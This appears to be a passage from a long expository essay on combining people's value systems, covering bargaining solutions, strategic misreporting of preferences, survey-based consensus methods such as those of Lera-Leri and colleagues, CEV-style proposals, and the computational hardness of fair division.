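Power can also come from bargaining skill. The usual way to represent this is to raise each member's gain to an exponent before multiplying. With the fallbacks reset to 0, exponents of 0.6 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben happen to give exactly the Kalai–Smorodinsky result. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, offered a model of how such differences might arise. Each player chooses how tough to be, and being tougher raises the risk that the talks break down. Two similar players split the pie equally, but a more risk-averse player gets a smaller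 share, and a parameter for bargaining strength can also make the split unequal.

Threats are a harsher source of power. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, a RAND paper of 1950, derived a solution both from axioms and from a model of the negotiation. The version published in 1953 extended his theory to cases in which threats can play a role. Suppose Ana has no sister to travel with, but can make staying at home so miserable for Ben that he would score it at −1. If Ben believes her, the product is highest when they choose P with certainty. Ana gets 1 and Ben gets 0.2, and she never has to carry out the threat.

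### Which disagreement point is fair

Nash's example shows how much a deal can depend on the fallback. The table gives the total value of what Bill and Jack own after the deal, under three assumptions about what would happen without one. The coin tosses in the middle row are a way to divide indivisible things equally.

| If the talks fail | Fallback (Bill, Jack) | Nash's solution (Bill, Jack) |
|---|---|---|
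| Each keeps his own things | 12, 6 | 24, 11 |
| A coin toss decides who gets each item | 17, 8 | 24, 11 |
| Bill seizes everything, and half of it is ruined | 17, 0 | 26.5, 9.5 |

Bill's fallback is the same in the last two rows. He does better in the last only because Jack would do worse.

A conflict baseline therefore rewards the capacity to hurt people. A status quo baseline avoids that, but it treats the present distribution as legitimate, however it came about. If Bill stole the box from Jack last week, the first row counts it as Bill's.

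Equal division starts from a position that neither person earned or seized. The members can then trade away things that somebody else values more. Suppose Bill and Jack each receive 264 tokens to spend on the nine items. At prices of 110 for the pen, 66 for the knife, and 44 each for the toy and the box, Bill spends all his tokens on those four. Jack spends all of his on the other five, at 96 for the book, 24 for the ball, and 48 each for the whip, the bat and the hat. Each could have afforded the other's purchases but prefers his own. The result is the same 24 and 11 as in the first two rows. The results match only because of the numbers Nash chose, and they would have differed if Bill had started out richer.

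Equal division works poorly for decisions that everyone must share. Ana and Ben can't each take half of a holiday together. They could instead each have an equal chance of deciding, and use this random dictatorship as the disagreement point. With their original options, the lake gives each a gain of 0.2 over the draw, and Nash's solution selects it. This treats them equally and still gets them the lake. The draw protects them from threats only if the winner isn't allowed to use the win to punish the loser.

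The practical argument for counting power is that people have to be willing to join a combined value system and stay in it, and anyone who can do better outside will refuse or leave. If Ana can have 0.5 with her sister, she won't accept a plan that offers her 0.4, even if it looks fair.

But the argument doesn't justify everything Nash's solution gives Ana. Q already gives her 0.6, so she has a reason to join even without any chance of P. Her outside option justifies a floor of 0.5 but doesn't by itself justify taking two fifths of Ben's expected score. Ana can threaten to stay away unless she gets more, but Ben can make the same threat, and both would lose if they carried it out.

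The objection from fairness is that a member's power has nothing to do with how much their wishes matter. Ben's hopes for his week off don't become less important when Ana's sister telephones. The objection is stronger for those who cannot bargain at all. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, observes that much moral progress came about because mistreated groups protested, went on strike and built movements, and that chickens can do none of these things. People who don't yet exist can't do them either. If weights follow negotiating power, they and the chickens count only as far as some powerful member happens to care about them.

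Under the representation criterion, power limits what a group can get its members to accept. The commenter's view that power is part of what faithful representation means is harder to defend. A group can guarantee Ana at least what she could really get by leaving without giving her threats any weight, provided it can stop her from carrying them out.

### Changing one's preferences before the talks

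Bargaining solutions can be manipulated even when the disagreement point is fair. Suppose Ana and Ben must divide £100, which they lose if they can't agree. Ben's utility is proportional to his share, while Ana's is the square root of hers, which makes her averse to risk. The Nash product is highest when Ana gets £33 and Ben gets £67. Ana gets less because she is risk-averse, even though the division involves no risk. If she pretends to value money as Ben does, she gets £50.

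Vincent Crawford and Hal Varian showed in 1979 that when two people divide a single good by Nash's rule, each does best to claim as little dislike of risk as the rules permit. If both do so, they split the good equally. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, extended the analysis to several goods and to a class of solutions that includes both Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. He showed that when each person lies in the way that best responds to the other's lie, the outcome can be any allocation that a market, subject to a constraint, would produce if both people had equal incomes and acted on their true preferences. Strategic lying can therefore lead to the same result as dividing the goods equally and then trading, but it need not, and the result requires goods to divide.

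With a shared decision, the lies can destroy the compromise. In the example of the mountains, the sea and the lake, suppose that staying at home is as bad for each member as their last choice. If both are honest, Nash's solution is the lake, at 0.7 each. If Ana claims to score the lake at only 0.4, the solution becomes a 1/6 chance of the mountains and a 5/6 chance of the lake. By their true scores, Ana then expects 0.75 and Ben 0.58. If Ben also claims to score the lake at 0.4, the lake appears worse for both than a coin toss between the mountains and the sea, so they toss the coin and each expects only 0.5 by their true scores.

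A system that could read people's values directly would catch these lies, but not a member whose values had really changed. Before the talks, Ana might train herself to dislike the lake until she scored it at 0.4. The system would then represent her new values accurately, and by her old values she would still have gained 0.05. If both members did this, the coin toss would be the right choice by their new values, although both would have preferred the lake by their old ones.

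People can't easily change their tastes today, but Forethought expects advanced technology to let them change their own nature dramatically. An AI system that negotiates for someone might also be easier to alter than a person. One defence is to combine the values that members held before they knew how the method would use them. This requires a record of those values and excludes later, honest changes of mind. To allow those changes, someone would have to determine whether Ana came to dislike the lake for strategic reasons or because she nearly drowned in it.

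### What people call the best compromise

The formal arguments leave open whether the product or the sum comes closer to what people regard as a good compromise. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested this with US adults recruited through the online marketplace Mechanical Turk. Participants imagined that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, each affecting three equally large groups, and chose the "best compromise". A proposal might shorten the wait for an appointment or the journey to it, lower the cost of a visit, or add years of life.

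In one scenario, one proposal saved the three groups $1, $101 and $101 per visit, and another saved each group $51. The first has the higher sum (203 against 153), but the second has the higher product (132,651 against 10,201). The remaining proposal saved no group more than $51.

The main test used 18 scenarios in which the sum and the product favoured different proposals. Some participants saw only the numbers. Others also saw a chart showing the sum as area, a chart showing the product as volume, or both. Each condition produced 216 responses to these scenarios.

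| Visual aid | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Area chart | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume chart | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both charts | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Random guessing would have given each proposal a third of the responses. The product won in every condition, including the one whose chart illustrated the sum, so people were not simply choosing the answer their chart showed. Without charts, 29 per cent of responses went to the proposal that neither rule favoured. Accuracy also fell without charts when the two rules agreed, which suggests that bare numbers confused some participants.

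Moore and colleagues gave language models the same scenarios, with written descriptions of the calculations in place of the charts. A 2023 version of GPT-4 performed best, and it favoured the product over the sum even more strongly than people did. But when both rules recommended the same proposal, it beat chance in the main scenarios only if it had read the description of the product calculation. In a second set of scenarios, with randomly chosen numbers, it beat chance under every condition. Smaller models performed closer to chance. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. But they show that a model can match people's choices when the rules disagree without weighing the options as people do.

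The human result is good evidence that participants did not simply add up the stated benefits. It is weaker evidence for a bargaining theory of fairness, because multiplying the benefits ranks proposals in the same order as adding their logarithms. A utilitarian participant who valued each extra dollar less than the last could therefore choose the even proposal too. Moore and colleagues included benefits other than money, but a tenth day off a waiting list may also matter less than the first.

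Where the product gave a different answer from other rules that favour equality, participants preferred it to Rawls's rule of helping the worst-off and to sums with a penalty for inequality, however large the penalty. A simple preference for equality therefore doesn't explain their choices. The sum and the product usually gave the same answer. They differed in 17 per cent of the randomly generated scenarios, and in only 89 of 12,600 cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare.

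The product's predictions also depend on what counts as zero. Suppose every household in the example already received $200 of help per visit, and we multiplied total help instead of new savings. The uneven proposal would then have the higher product, about 18.2 million against 15.8 million. We can't tell from the experiments whether people would agree with that ranking, or whether they think the total or the new saving is the right thing to count.

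A majority can be wrong about fairness, and these participants were all in one country and had no stake in the outcomes they judged. Still, a group that wants its members to accept a method has reason to care which results ordinary people see as compromises. The study did not test negotiating power, because its groups were equal in size and none of them could walk away. Testing the commenter's qualification would require giving one group a better fallback and asking whether that group should receive more.

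## Finding the consensus closest to the members

Nash's product and Harsanyi's sum both judge a plan by what each member gets from it. A group can instead compare value systems directly, by writing each member's as a list of numbers and adopting the list that differs least from all of them. This lets a computer calculate the representation criterion, but the result depends on how the group adds up the differences.

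### Medians, means and midpoints

Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, measure total disagreement with a formula that the decision researchers González-Pachón and Romero developed:

Uₚ = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ |rᵢⱼ − sⱼ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here rᵢⱼ is the number that member i gives to value j, sⱼ is that value's number in the combined system, and wᵢ is the member's weight. The method chooses the sⱼ that minimise Uₚ. The exponent p, which is at least 1, determines how much worse one large gap is than several small ones. Doubling a gap doubles its contribution to the sum if p is 1, quadruples it if p is 2, and multiplies it by 1,024 if p is 10. As p grows without limit, only the largest gap matters.

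Suppose five members hold thrift at strengths of 0, 0, 0, 0.4 and 1, and all have the same weight.

| Exponent p | Combined strength | Total of the gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 1.68 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.37 | 1.77 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

With p = 1, the result is the median. Raising the combined strength from 0 to 0.1 would move it closer to two members but further from three. With p = 2, the result is the mean, as Lera-Leri and colleagues prove for any set of weights. With p = ∞, it is the midpoint between the two most extreme members, whatever the others think.

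Goetz's average system is therefore the consensus for p = 2. However much internal conflict it contains, it represents the members in the sense that no other system has a smaller sum of squared gaps. But a group that measures closeness differently should adopt a different system.

A clear advantage of the median is that members gain nothing by lying if each wants the combined strength to be as near as possible to their own. Under the mean, the member at 0.4 can claim a strength of 1 and raise the result from 0.28 to exactly 0.4, whereas the same lie doesn't change the median.

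The median also has serious drawbacks. With two equally weighted members, it gives no guidance, because every strength from Ana's to Ben's, including both of theirs, has the same total disagreement. In larger groups, it can remove every value from the consensus. In the village with three households, each business and each cause belongs to only one household, so each of the six values has a median strength of 0 and the consensus for p = 1 is empty. With p = 2, each value has a strength of one third, and with unlimited p, each has a strength of one half.

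Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 "utilitarian" and unlimited p "egalitarian". These labels fit only if a member's loss equals the gap between their value system and the group's. A villager might hardly notice a large gap over orchards yet suffer badly from a small one over the stable. The formula doesn't account for this difference unless someone rescales the numbers first.

### Thirty-four countries

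Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues first tried the method on the European Values Study, a large survey of attitudes, in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022). The members were 34 countries and the values were religiosity and permissiveness. A country's strength for religiosity was the share of its respondents who called religion important in their lives, and the remaining share was its strength for permissiveness. Georgia had the highest strength for religiosity, 0.94, and the Czech Republic the lowest, 0.22.

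The 2024 paper gives the combined strength of religiosity for several exponents. Religiosity takes priority over permissiveness when the figure is above 0.5.

| Exponent p | Countries weighted equally | Countries weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| Unlimited | 0.580 | 0.580 |

The countries are evenly divided on religiosity, with seventeen above 0.5 and seventeen below it. The two in the middle are Lithuania at 0.48 and Russia at 0.51, and any number between theirs has the same total disagreement. A consensus of 0.504 therefore fits the countries no better than 0.49 would, and it is not evidence that Europeans lean towards religiosity.

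The figure of 0.58 is halfway between the answers of Georgia and the Czech Republic. The other 32 countries could give any answers between those two without affecting it. Population makes no difference either, because the weights drop out when only the largest gap counts.

When countries are weighted by population, the priority changes from permissiveness to religiosity between p = 2 and p = 3. Lera-Leri and colleagues explain that higher exponents pull the consensus towards the most extreme countries, above all Georgia. The change also depends on treating countries as the members. With p = 2 and population weights, the combined figure is roughly the share of all these countries' people who call religion important, which is just under half. If each person were a member instead, with a strength of 1 for religiosity if they call religion important and 0 if they do not, everyone would be equally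 far from a consensus of 0.5. The larger camp would therefore always pull the consensus to its own side, and no finite exponent could put religiosity first. With countries as members, the priority changes because the most religious countries are further from an even split than the least religious ones.

The method also combines people's views of what each value implies. For each country, Lera-Leri and colleagues recorded how religious and non-religious respondents judged divorce and parenthood by same-sex couples, on a scale from −1 to 1. With p = 1 and equal weights, the consensus judgement of same-sex parents is negative for both groups (−0.288 and −0.054). Weighting by population makes both judgements positive (0.007 and 0.187).

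Another weakness of unlimited p is that it minimises only the largest disagreement, so it leaves less divisive questions partly undecided and needs a second rule to settle them. In these judgements, the largest disagreement is over how non-religious people judge same-sex parents, where Azerbaijan scores −0.85 and Iceland 0.70. No consensus can be closer than 0.775 to both, so the formula treats all consensus judgements of divorce as equally good if they are less than 0.775 from every country's. This probably explains why the 2022 paper gives the non-religious consensus on divorce as 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives it as 0.159.

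### A Dutch energy survey

The 2024 paper also used a consultation in which residents of Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, divided 100 points among six energy policies and explained their choices. From the answers of 795 people, researchers estimated how each person ranked five values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. Each value's score was the total number of points the person gave to the policies it was relevant to. For example, if someone gave the first four policies 30, 40, 10 and 20 points and thought self-determination was relevant only to the first two, self-determination scored 70. If two values tied, the one the person had mentioned in an explanation ranked higher.

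With p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first, and the other three values tie behind them. For every whole-number p that the paper reports from 2 to 10, cost-effectiveness leads alone and nature comes second. With unlimited p, all five values tie at position 3, so the consensus gives no value priority. The largest gap between a resident's ranking and the consensus falls from three positions to two, which seems to benefit the people furthest from the majority, while the average gap grows by up to 8 per cent.

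Lera-Leri and colleagues also combined the residents' views about which values were relevant to which policies. The most common link, made by 45.2 per cent of residents, was between leadership and letting the municipality take charge. Only 0.4 per cent linked leadership with becoming a major energy supplier. With p = 1, both links get a score of 0, because neither has a majority. With unlimited p, both get 0.5, because at least one resident made each link and at least one did not. Only exponents in between give the two links different scores, and with p = 2 each score equals the percentage of residents who made the link.

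### Who chooses the exponent

Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice of p to a decision-maker. They recommend plotting how far each consensus is from the results for p = 1 and p = ∞, and finding the value of p at which the two distances are equal. This transition point was near 3 in the Dutch data and between 2 and 3 in the European data. A value of 2.5 can therefore count as utilitarian in one group and egalitarian in another, so a decision-maker can't choose p on principle without looking at the members' answers.

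Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, write that a low exponent suits people who mostly agree, while a high one may help a minority whose needs the majority overlooks, such as residents who want a town to replace stairs with ramps. They add that an organiser might choose p = 1 to under-represent a small group that only wants to undermine the process. This may sometimes be justified, but it means that an organiser who has seen the answers can use the exponent to decide whether a group is a minority to protect or an outlier to ignore.

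The members could choose the exponent p themselves. In 2025, Trevorrow and Ajmeri proposed a method for this, HCVA, in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*. Each member says how strongly they prefer an egalitarian principle to a utilitarian one, and HCVA uses these answers to select p. Combining the answers also requires an exponent, so HCVA combines them repeatedly, starting with p = 1 and raising p by 0.1 each time until the result hardly changes. It then averages all the results and selects the exponent whose result is closest to that average.

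Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested HCVA on data for 23 countries from the 2016 European Social Survey, using two values, tradition and having a good time, and the countries' views on a proposed EU-wide social benefit scheme. They measured support for the egalitarian principle with a question about whether a fair society should have only small differences in living standards. HCVA selected an exponent of 2.5. They then counted each country as a vote for the consensus closest to its own value system.

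| Method | Exponent | Countries' first choices | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCVA | 2.5 | 10 | 0.114 |
| Transition point | 2.2 | 7 | 0.062 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | 4 | 0.318 |
| Several exponents at once | – | 1 | 0.076 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 1 | 0.651 |

HCVA won the vote, but the transition point had a smaller median gap. The two methods produced nearly identical value systems. For example, the strength of tradition was 0.36 under HCVA and 0.35 at the transition point. Trevorrow and Ajmeri invented eight sets of preferences between the two principles, and the transition point won the vote in seven of them. HCVA won only when the countries' principles strongly favoured their own values.

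HCVA's method for selecting the exponent also has a problem, at least as the paper describes it. If every country swapped its support for the two principles, so that strong egalitarians became equally strong utilitarians, the combined results and their mean would all be reversed in the same way. The same exponent would still be closest, so a utilitarian Europe would get the same 2.5 as an egalitarian one. Letting members choose the principle is a reasonable aim, but this procedure seems to respond to how spread out their answers are rather than to which principle they favour.

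### Similar values, different decisions

Even with a well-chosen exponent, two value systems can have similar numbers and lead to different choices. Suppose a host holds thrift at 0.51 and hospitality at 0.49, and serves a cheap dinner if thrift is stronger or a generous one if hospitality is. A consensus with the two numbers swapped differs by only 0.02 on each value, but it leads to the generous dinner. For a second host, who holds thrift at 0.9 and hospitality at 0.1, a consensus of 0.6 and 0.4 differs by 0.3 on each value but still leads to the cheap dinner this host would choose.

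Abia and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the combined value system whose decisions differ least from those of the members' own systems. They call this minimal decision divergence. It would suit a group with few options, because the work grows with the number of actions to compare. A group with many options would have to rely on a sample.

Abia and colleagues also describe a problem that arises when members use the same word for different things. Two citizens may both put security first, though one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other thinks it requires strict gun control. The consensus will also put security first, but if one citizen scores carrying a gun as 1 for security and the other scores it as −1, the mean is 0, so the group's top value gives no guidance on the question they care about most. Abia and colleagues suggest using separate labels, such as "public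 security" and "private security", or leaving a value out of the consensus if people's interpretations differ too much. Leaving values out makes the consensus tidier by dropping the ones people disagree about.

### Several agreements instead of one

A group can also divide into subgroups, each with its own combined value system, instead of seeking a single consensus. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for doing this. Every member has a tolerance, which limits how different another member's value system can be before the two lose contact. At each step, members' values move towards those of their contacts, but their original values also pull them back. Contacts form and break during this process, and the members who remain connected end up with a shared system.

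The pull of a member's original values is stronger for the values they care about most. The penalty for a gap is

(gap ÷ (1 − weight))²

where the weight is the share of the member's total concern that the value receives. If two friends both rate the safety of a private car at 3 and their group settles on 4, the penalty is 6.25 for the friend who gives safety a weight of 0.6 but only about 2 for the friend who gives it 0.3. This partly answers the complaint that equal gaps can matter unequally.

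The researchers applied the method to 876 participants in the Dutch survey, setting everyone's tolerance from the distances between pairs of participants. The method produced 45 groups when the tolerance was the lower quartile of those distances, 8 at the median, 3 at the upper quartile and 1 at the maximum. The eight groups disagreed sharply about policy. One ranked becoming a major energy supplier first, and another ranked it last. Among 36 European countries, tolerances at the lower quartile, median and upper quartile produced 11, 2 and 1 groups. Of the two groups at the median, one was mostly eastern countries, plus Italy and Portugal, and leaned towards religiosity, while the other was mostly western countries and leaned towards permissiveness.

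Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues found that members were generally better represented with several agreements than with one. This is largely to be expected, because an agreement among fewer people can fit each of them more closely. At the lowest tolerance, many of the 45 groups contained only one person, so their members were perfectly represented without any values being combined. Separate agreements also help only if separate decisions are possible. A municipality could adopt different energy policies in different districts, but Ana and Ben can't use two agreements to choose one holiday.

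Someone must therefore decide how much representation an additional group should buy. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, put this trade-off into a single score:

score = conciseness ÷ (1 − representativeness)

Representativeness is the average share of a member's choices that their group's value system predicts correctly, so it measures agreement on decisions. Conciseness is the share of choices on which the two most similar groups' value systems disagree, so it is high when no two groups are near-duplicates.

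They tested the score on 388 Swiss rail travellers, each of whom had made nine choices between two routes. The three values were time, cost and comfort.

| Number of value systems | Representativeness |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 2 | 81.5% |
| 3 | 84.5% |

The single system relied almost entirely on comfort and gave no weight to time or cost. With three systems, about 262 travellers belonged to a comfort group, 88 to a group that cared mainly about time, and 38 to one that cared mainly about cost. The cost group had incomes about 9 per cent below average and included more people travelling to shop. The single system therefore omits what this tenth of the sample cares about most. The dominance of comfort may be partly an artefact, because in the 28 per cent of comparisons where one route had fewer changes and the other had more frequent trains, the model could treat either route as the more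 comfortable.

The formula sets how much representativeness must rise to make up for a loss of conciseness. With three groups, conciseness was 0.429, and a gain of one percentage point in representativeness would make up for a fall to 0.401. Two groups scored better than three, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues preferred three because two groups represented people hardly better than one. Their judgement seems sensible, but it means that they, rather than the formula or the travellers, decided the final balance between the two aims.

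### Rewarding a short and consistent system

In these methods, tidiness concerns the number of groups, but it can also apply to the combined value system itself. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, proposed this in 2010 under the name coherent aggregated volition. He wanted a set of goals and beliefs that scores well on four criteria: logical consistency, compactness, similarity to the members' own goals and beliefs, and evidence for its assumptions about the world. The first two are standards of simplicity, and the third is how faithfully the set represents the members.

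Evidence differs from the other three because it can correct the members' beliefs without overruling their goals. A system with accurate odds could refuse to let the two overconfident duellists fight and still serve what each of them wants. The distinction is less clear when a goal depends on a belief. If a member wants the village to keep a holy day because of a belief the evidence doesn't support, correcting the belief may remove the reason for the goal.

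Making the combined system more compact can directly make it less representative. Suppose a designer applies a fixed penalty for every value in the system, and measures similarity by the mean squared gap between a value's strength for each member and its strength in the system. If the designer keeps a value, its best strength is the members' mean, m. Dropping the value raises the mean squared gap by m², so the designer should drop it whenever the penalty is greater than m².

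In a hypothetical village of a hundred people, everyone mildly values quiet evenings, at a strength of 0.3. Twenty of them also value the village chapel at full strength, and the other eighty don't care about it. The mean strengths are 0.3 and 0.2, so dropping quiet evenings would increase the mean squared distance from the villagers by 0.09, and dropping the chapel would increase it by 0.04. With a penalty of 0.05 for each value kept, the system keeps everyone's mild preference and discards what matters most to a fifth of the village. If only ten people cared about the chapel, a penalty just above 0.01 would remove it. Halving the size of a devoted minority therefore reduces the penalty needed to remove its value to a quarter of what it was.

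Whoever sets the weights on the four scores decides how large that penalty is. A group could avoid setting weights in advance by listing every system that no other system beats on all four scores. But the list would probably include both a long system with the chapel and a shorter one without it, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

### Fitting one function to conflicting preferences

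In work published in 2019, Stuart Armstrong made coherence a requirement. He was mainly concerned with turning one person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function. His method starts from partial preferences, which are comparisons a person makes while holding most other things fixed, such as preferring a quiet street to a noisy one at the same rent. It then minimises a quantity called energy to find the utility function that departs least from these preferences.

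A simple energy of this kind is

E = Σ k × (U(a) − U(b) − d)²

Each term stands for one partial preference for a over b. The number d is how much better a should score, and k is the preference's weight. This energy is convex, or bowl-shaped, so any search that keeps moving downhill ends at the lowest level. Goetz's measure can have several separate low points.

To see what the method gives up, suppose someone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, each by 1. If all three preferences have equal weight, the energy is lowest when x, y and z have the same score, so the cycle cancels out. If the preference for z over x has a quarter of the weight of each of the others, the best fit scores x at 1, y at 0.5 and z at 0. This halves the two stronger preferences and reverses the weaker one.

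The method therefore gives up some faithfulness to individual preferences to get a function that an agent can maximise, and the weights determine how much. Armstrong would let people's preferences about their own preferences influence those weights. For instance, if someone wishes they cared less about status, their preferences about status could count for less. The person would then partly determine the weights, although a designer must still decide how much such wishes count.

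Applying the same idea to a group raises the old problem of scale. If the designer pools everyone's partial preferences, a member who has stated a hundred comparisons influences the function far more than one who has stated five. Dividing each member's weights by the number of their comparisons would correct this, but would also make each preference of a thoughtful member count for less.

A designer might also want a smoother function, with fewer large differences between outcomes, and can add a penalty of λ × (U(a) − U(b))² for each comparison. For a single preference of weight k taken alone, the penalty shrinks the difference in scores from d to d × k/(k + λ). If λ is 1, a preference with a weight of 1 keeps half its size, while one with a weight of 0.1 keeps only 9 per cent. As λ increases, the lightly weighted preferences become negligible first. In a group, these would belong to the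 members to whom the designer had given little weight.

### Acting only on agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, published in 2004, deals with conflict between people's values by limiting what the AI does. The AI would extrapolate what people would want if they were better informed and more like the people they wished to be, and act only where these wishes agree. For Yudkowsky, the degree of agreement depends on how many people share a wish, how strongly they hold it and how clear it is. He thought a strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. He also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to bring one about.

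This gives up scope in exchange for agreement. A strong objection can stop a plan, which protects minorities from some of the harm that a compact majority system could do to them. But it also favours whatever happens when the AI does nothing. Suppose Ana and Ben can choose only between the mountains and the sea, and each would slightly prefer staying at home to the other's favourite. Each gives their own favourite a score of 1, home 0 and the other's favourite −0.1. An AI that considers the trips one at a time leaves them at home, because they don't agree on either. Yet both would accept a coin toss, which gives each of them an expected score of 0.45. The AI can therefore find more agreement if it considers packages and lotteries as well as single options.

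The required level of agreement also determines whose wishes have any effect. Suppose the residents who want ramps in place of stairs live among townspeople who neither want the ramps nor mind them. If the AI requires only a strong wish and no strong objection, it builds the ramps. If it requires most people to want them, it does nothing, and the residents who can't use stairs go without ramps that nobody opposes.

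Extrapolation makes the level of agreement harder to judge. The more a procedure assumes that people would come to think alike, the more agreement it will find, and some of that agreement may come from dropping wishes that people would have kept. Yudkowsky wanted people's extrapolated wishes to govern the procedure too, so that it could be revised. But the programmers would have to write the first version, including its standard for how much agreement is enough.

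## The computing cost of a fair optimum

A group that has agreed on an objective still has to find the option that scores highest on it, and there may be very many. Ana and Ben can divide 50 items between them in 2⁵⁰ ways, or about a million billion. A computer that checked a million of these a second would take about 36 years to check them all, and ten more items would multiply the time by about a thousand.

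Some problems with many options can be solved without checking every one. To get the highest total value, Ana and Ben can give each item to whoever values it more, which takes only 50 comparisons. Computer scientists therefore look at how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. They call the growth polynomial if it is no faster than some fixed power of the size, such as its square or cube. Doubling the size then multiplies the work by about 4 or 8. By contrast, adding just one item doubles the work of searching through every division.

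A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Those problems include many in packing, timetabling and routing for which researchers have found no such method despite looking. Most researchers believe that none exists, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. NP-hardness describes the worst cases, so many cases of an NP-hard problem may be easy to solve.

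### Sharing out indivisible items

Suppose a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. Maximising the total is then easy, as with the 50 items, but maximising the smallest share, the value of the worst-off person's bundle, is NP-hard. Maximising the Nash product, here the product of the values of everyone's bundles, is also NP-hard.

Four items are enough to show the difference. Ana and Ben both value them at 5, 4, 3 and 2.

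| One bundle | Other bundle | Shares | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2 | 4, 3 | 7 and 7 | 49 |
| 5, 3 | 4, 2 | 8 and 6 | 48 |
| 5, 4 | 3, 2 | 9 and 5 | 45 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 5 | 9 and 5 | 45 |
| 5, 3, 2 | 4 | 10 and 4 | 40 |
| 5, 4, 2 | 3 | 11 and 3 | 33 |
| 5, 4, 3 | 2 | 12 and 2 | 24 |
| 5, 4, 3, 2 | nothing | 14 and 0 | 0 |

The sum is 14 in every row, so an agent that maximised it could just as well give everything to Ana. Maximising either the smallest share or the product gives 7 and 7. Finding that split requires finding which items add up to exactly half the total. This is the partition problem, which is NP-hard.

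When the values are small whole numbers, a shortcut is to go through the items one at a time and list every total that a bundle could have. The 5 makes totals of 0 and 5 possible, the 4 adds 4 and 9, and the 3 adds 3, 7, 8 and 12. Since 7 is now on the list, an even split exists. With 50 items worth at most 100 each, the list never has more than 5,001 totals, so the calculation takes about 250,000 steps. It becomes unmanageable only when the values have many digits.

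The shortcut doesn't extend to large groups. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* that maximising the Nash product is strongly NP-hard even if everyone has the same values, so it stays hard when those values are small numbers. The proof starts from the problem of sorting, say, 300 items into 100 groups of three with equal totals.

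The problem is hard because the items can't be divided. If Ana and Ben could cut every item in half, they would immediately have 7 each. Chen and Hooker (2021), in *A Guide to Formulating Equity and Fairness in an Optimization Model*, explain that when quantities are continuous and constraints are linear, maximising the smallest share is a linear program, which standard software solves very well, and maximising the Nash product is only moderately difficult. Both problems become harder when the choices are discrete.

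The fair objective is sometimes easier to optimise. In one of Chen and Hooker's examples, a doctor has a limited budget for patients whose treatments differ in cost and benefit. Finding the set of treatments that gives the most total benefit within the budget is NP-hard, but maximising the outcome of the worst-off patient is easy. To test whether a given minimum outcome is achievable, the doctor identifies every patient who would fall below it without treatment, then checks that treatment would raise each of them to that minimum and that the budget covers it.

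When an exact answer takes too long to compute, an approximation may be good enough. Researchers usually judge approximations to the Nash product by the geometric mean of the shares, which for two people is the square root of the product. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025), a survey, reports a polynomial-time method that always reaches at least 0.692 of the best possible geometric mean. Lee (2015) proved in *APX-Hardness of Maximizing Nash Social Welfare with Indivisible Items* that such methods cannot get arbitrarily close to the best mean unless P = NP, and the survey puts the limit at about 0.999 of it.

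If everyone has the same values, a simple method does much better. It hands out the items from the most valuable to the least, each to whoever's items are worth the least so far, and its result is always within a factor of 1.061 of the best. With the items above, it gives 5 to Ana, 4 and 3 to Ben, and 2 to Ana, which is the even split. With items worth 3, 3, 2, 2 and 2, it produces totals of 7 and 5, although 6 and 6 is possible, and the geometric mean is 1.4 per cent below the best possible. Yang and colleagues trained a neural network on the same task, and in 3,000 test cases with up to 20 people and 100 items, its average result matched the simple method's to four decimal places. *An Additive Approximation Scheme for the Nash Social Welfare Maximization* (Inoue and Kobayashi, 2022) showed that a polynomial-time method can get closer still, to within any chosen fraction of the most valuable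 item's worth.

According to the survey, a computer can find the exact maximum of the Nash product in polynomial time if each item is worth either 0 or 1 to each person, or if nobody wants more than two of the items. With three possible values, or three wanted items, the problem is NP-hard again. *Fair Division* (2020), an article written from a computer scientist's perspective, reports that the website Spliddit used the Nash rule every day. It quotes a claim that the solution "can be easily computed in practice" and calls this perhaps a little strong for an NP-hard problem. Both remarks can be right, because most inheritances involve few heirs and few items.

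### Combining rankings

Members often supply rankings instead of values. The Kemeny rule, which John Kemeny proposed in 1959, selects the ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the members' rankings. A disagreement is a pair of options that a member puts in the opposite order. The Borda count gives an option one point each time a member ranks it above another option, then orders the options by their total points.

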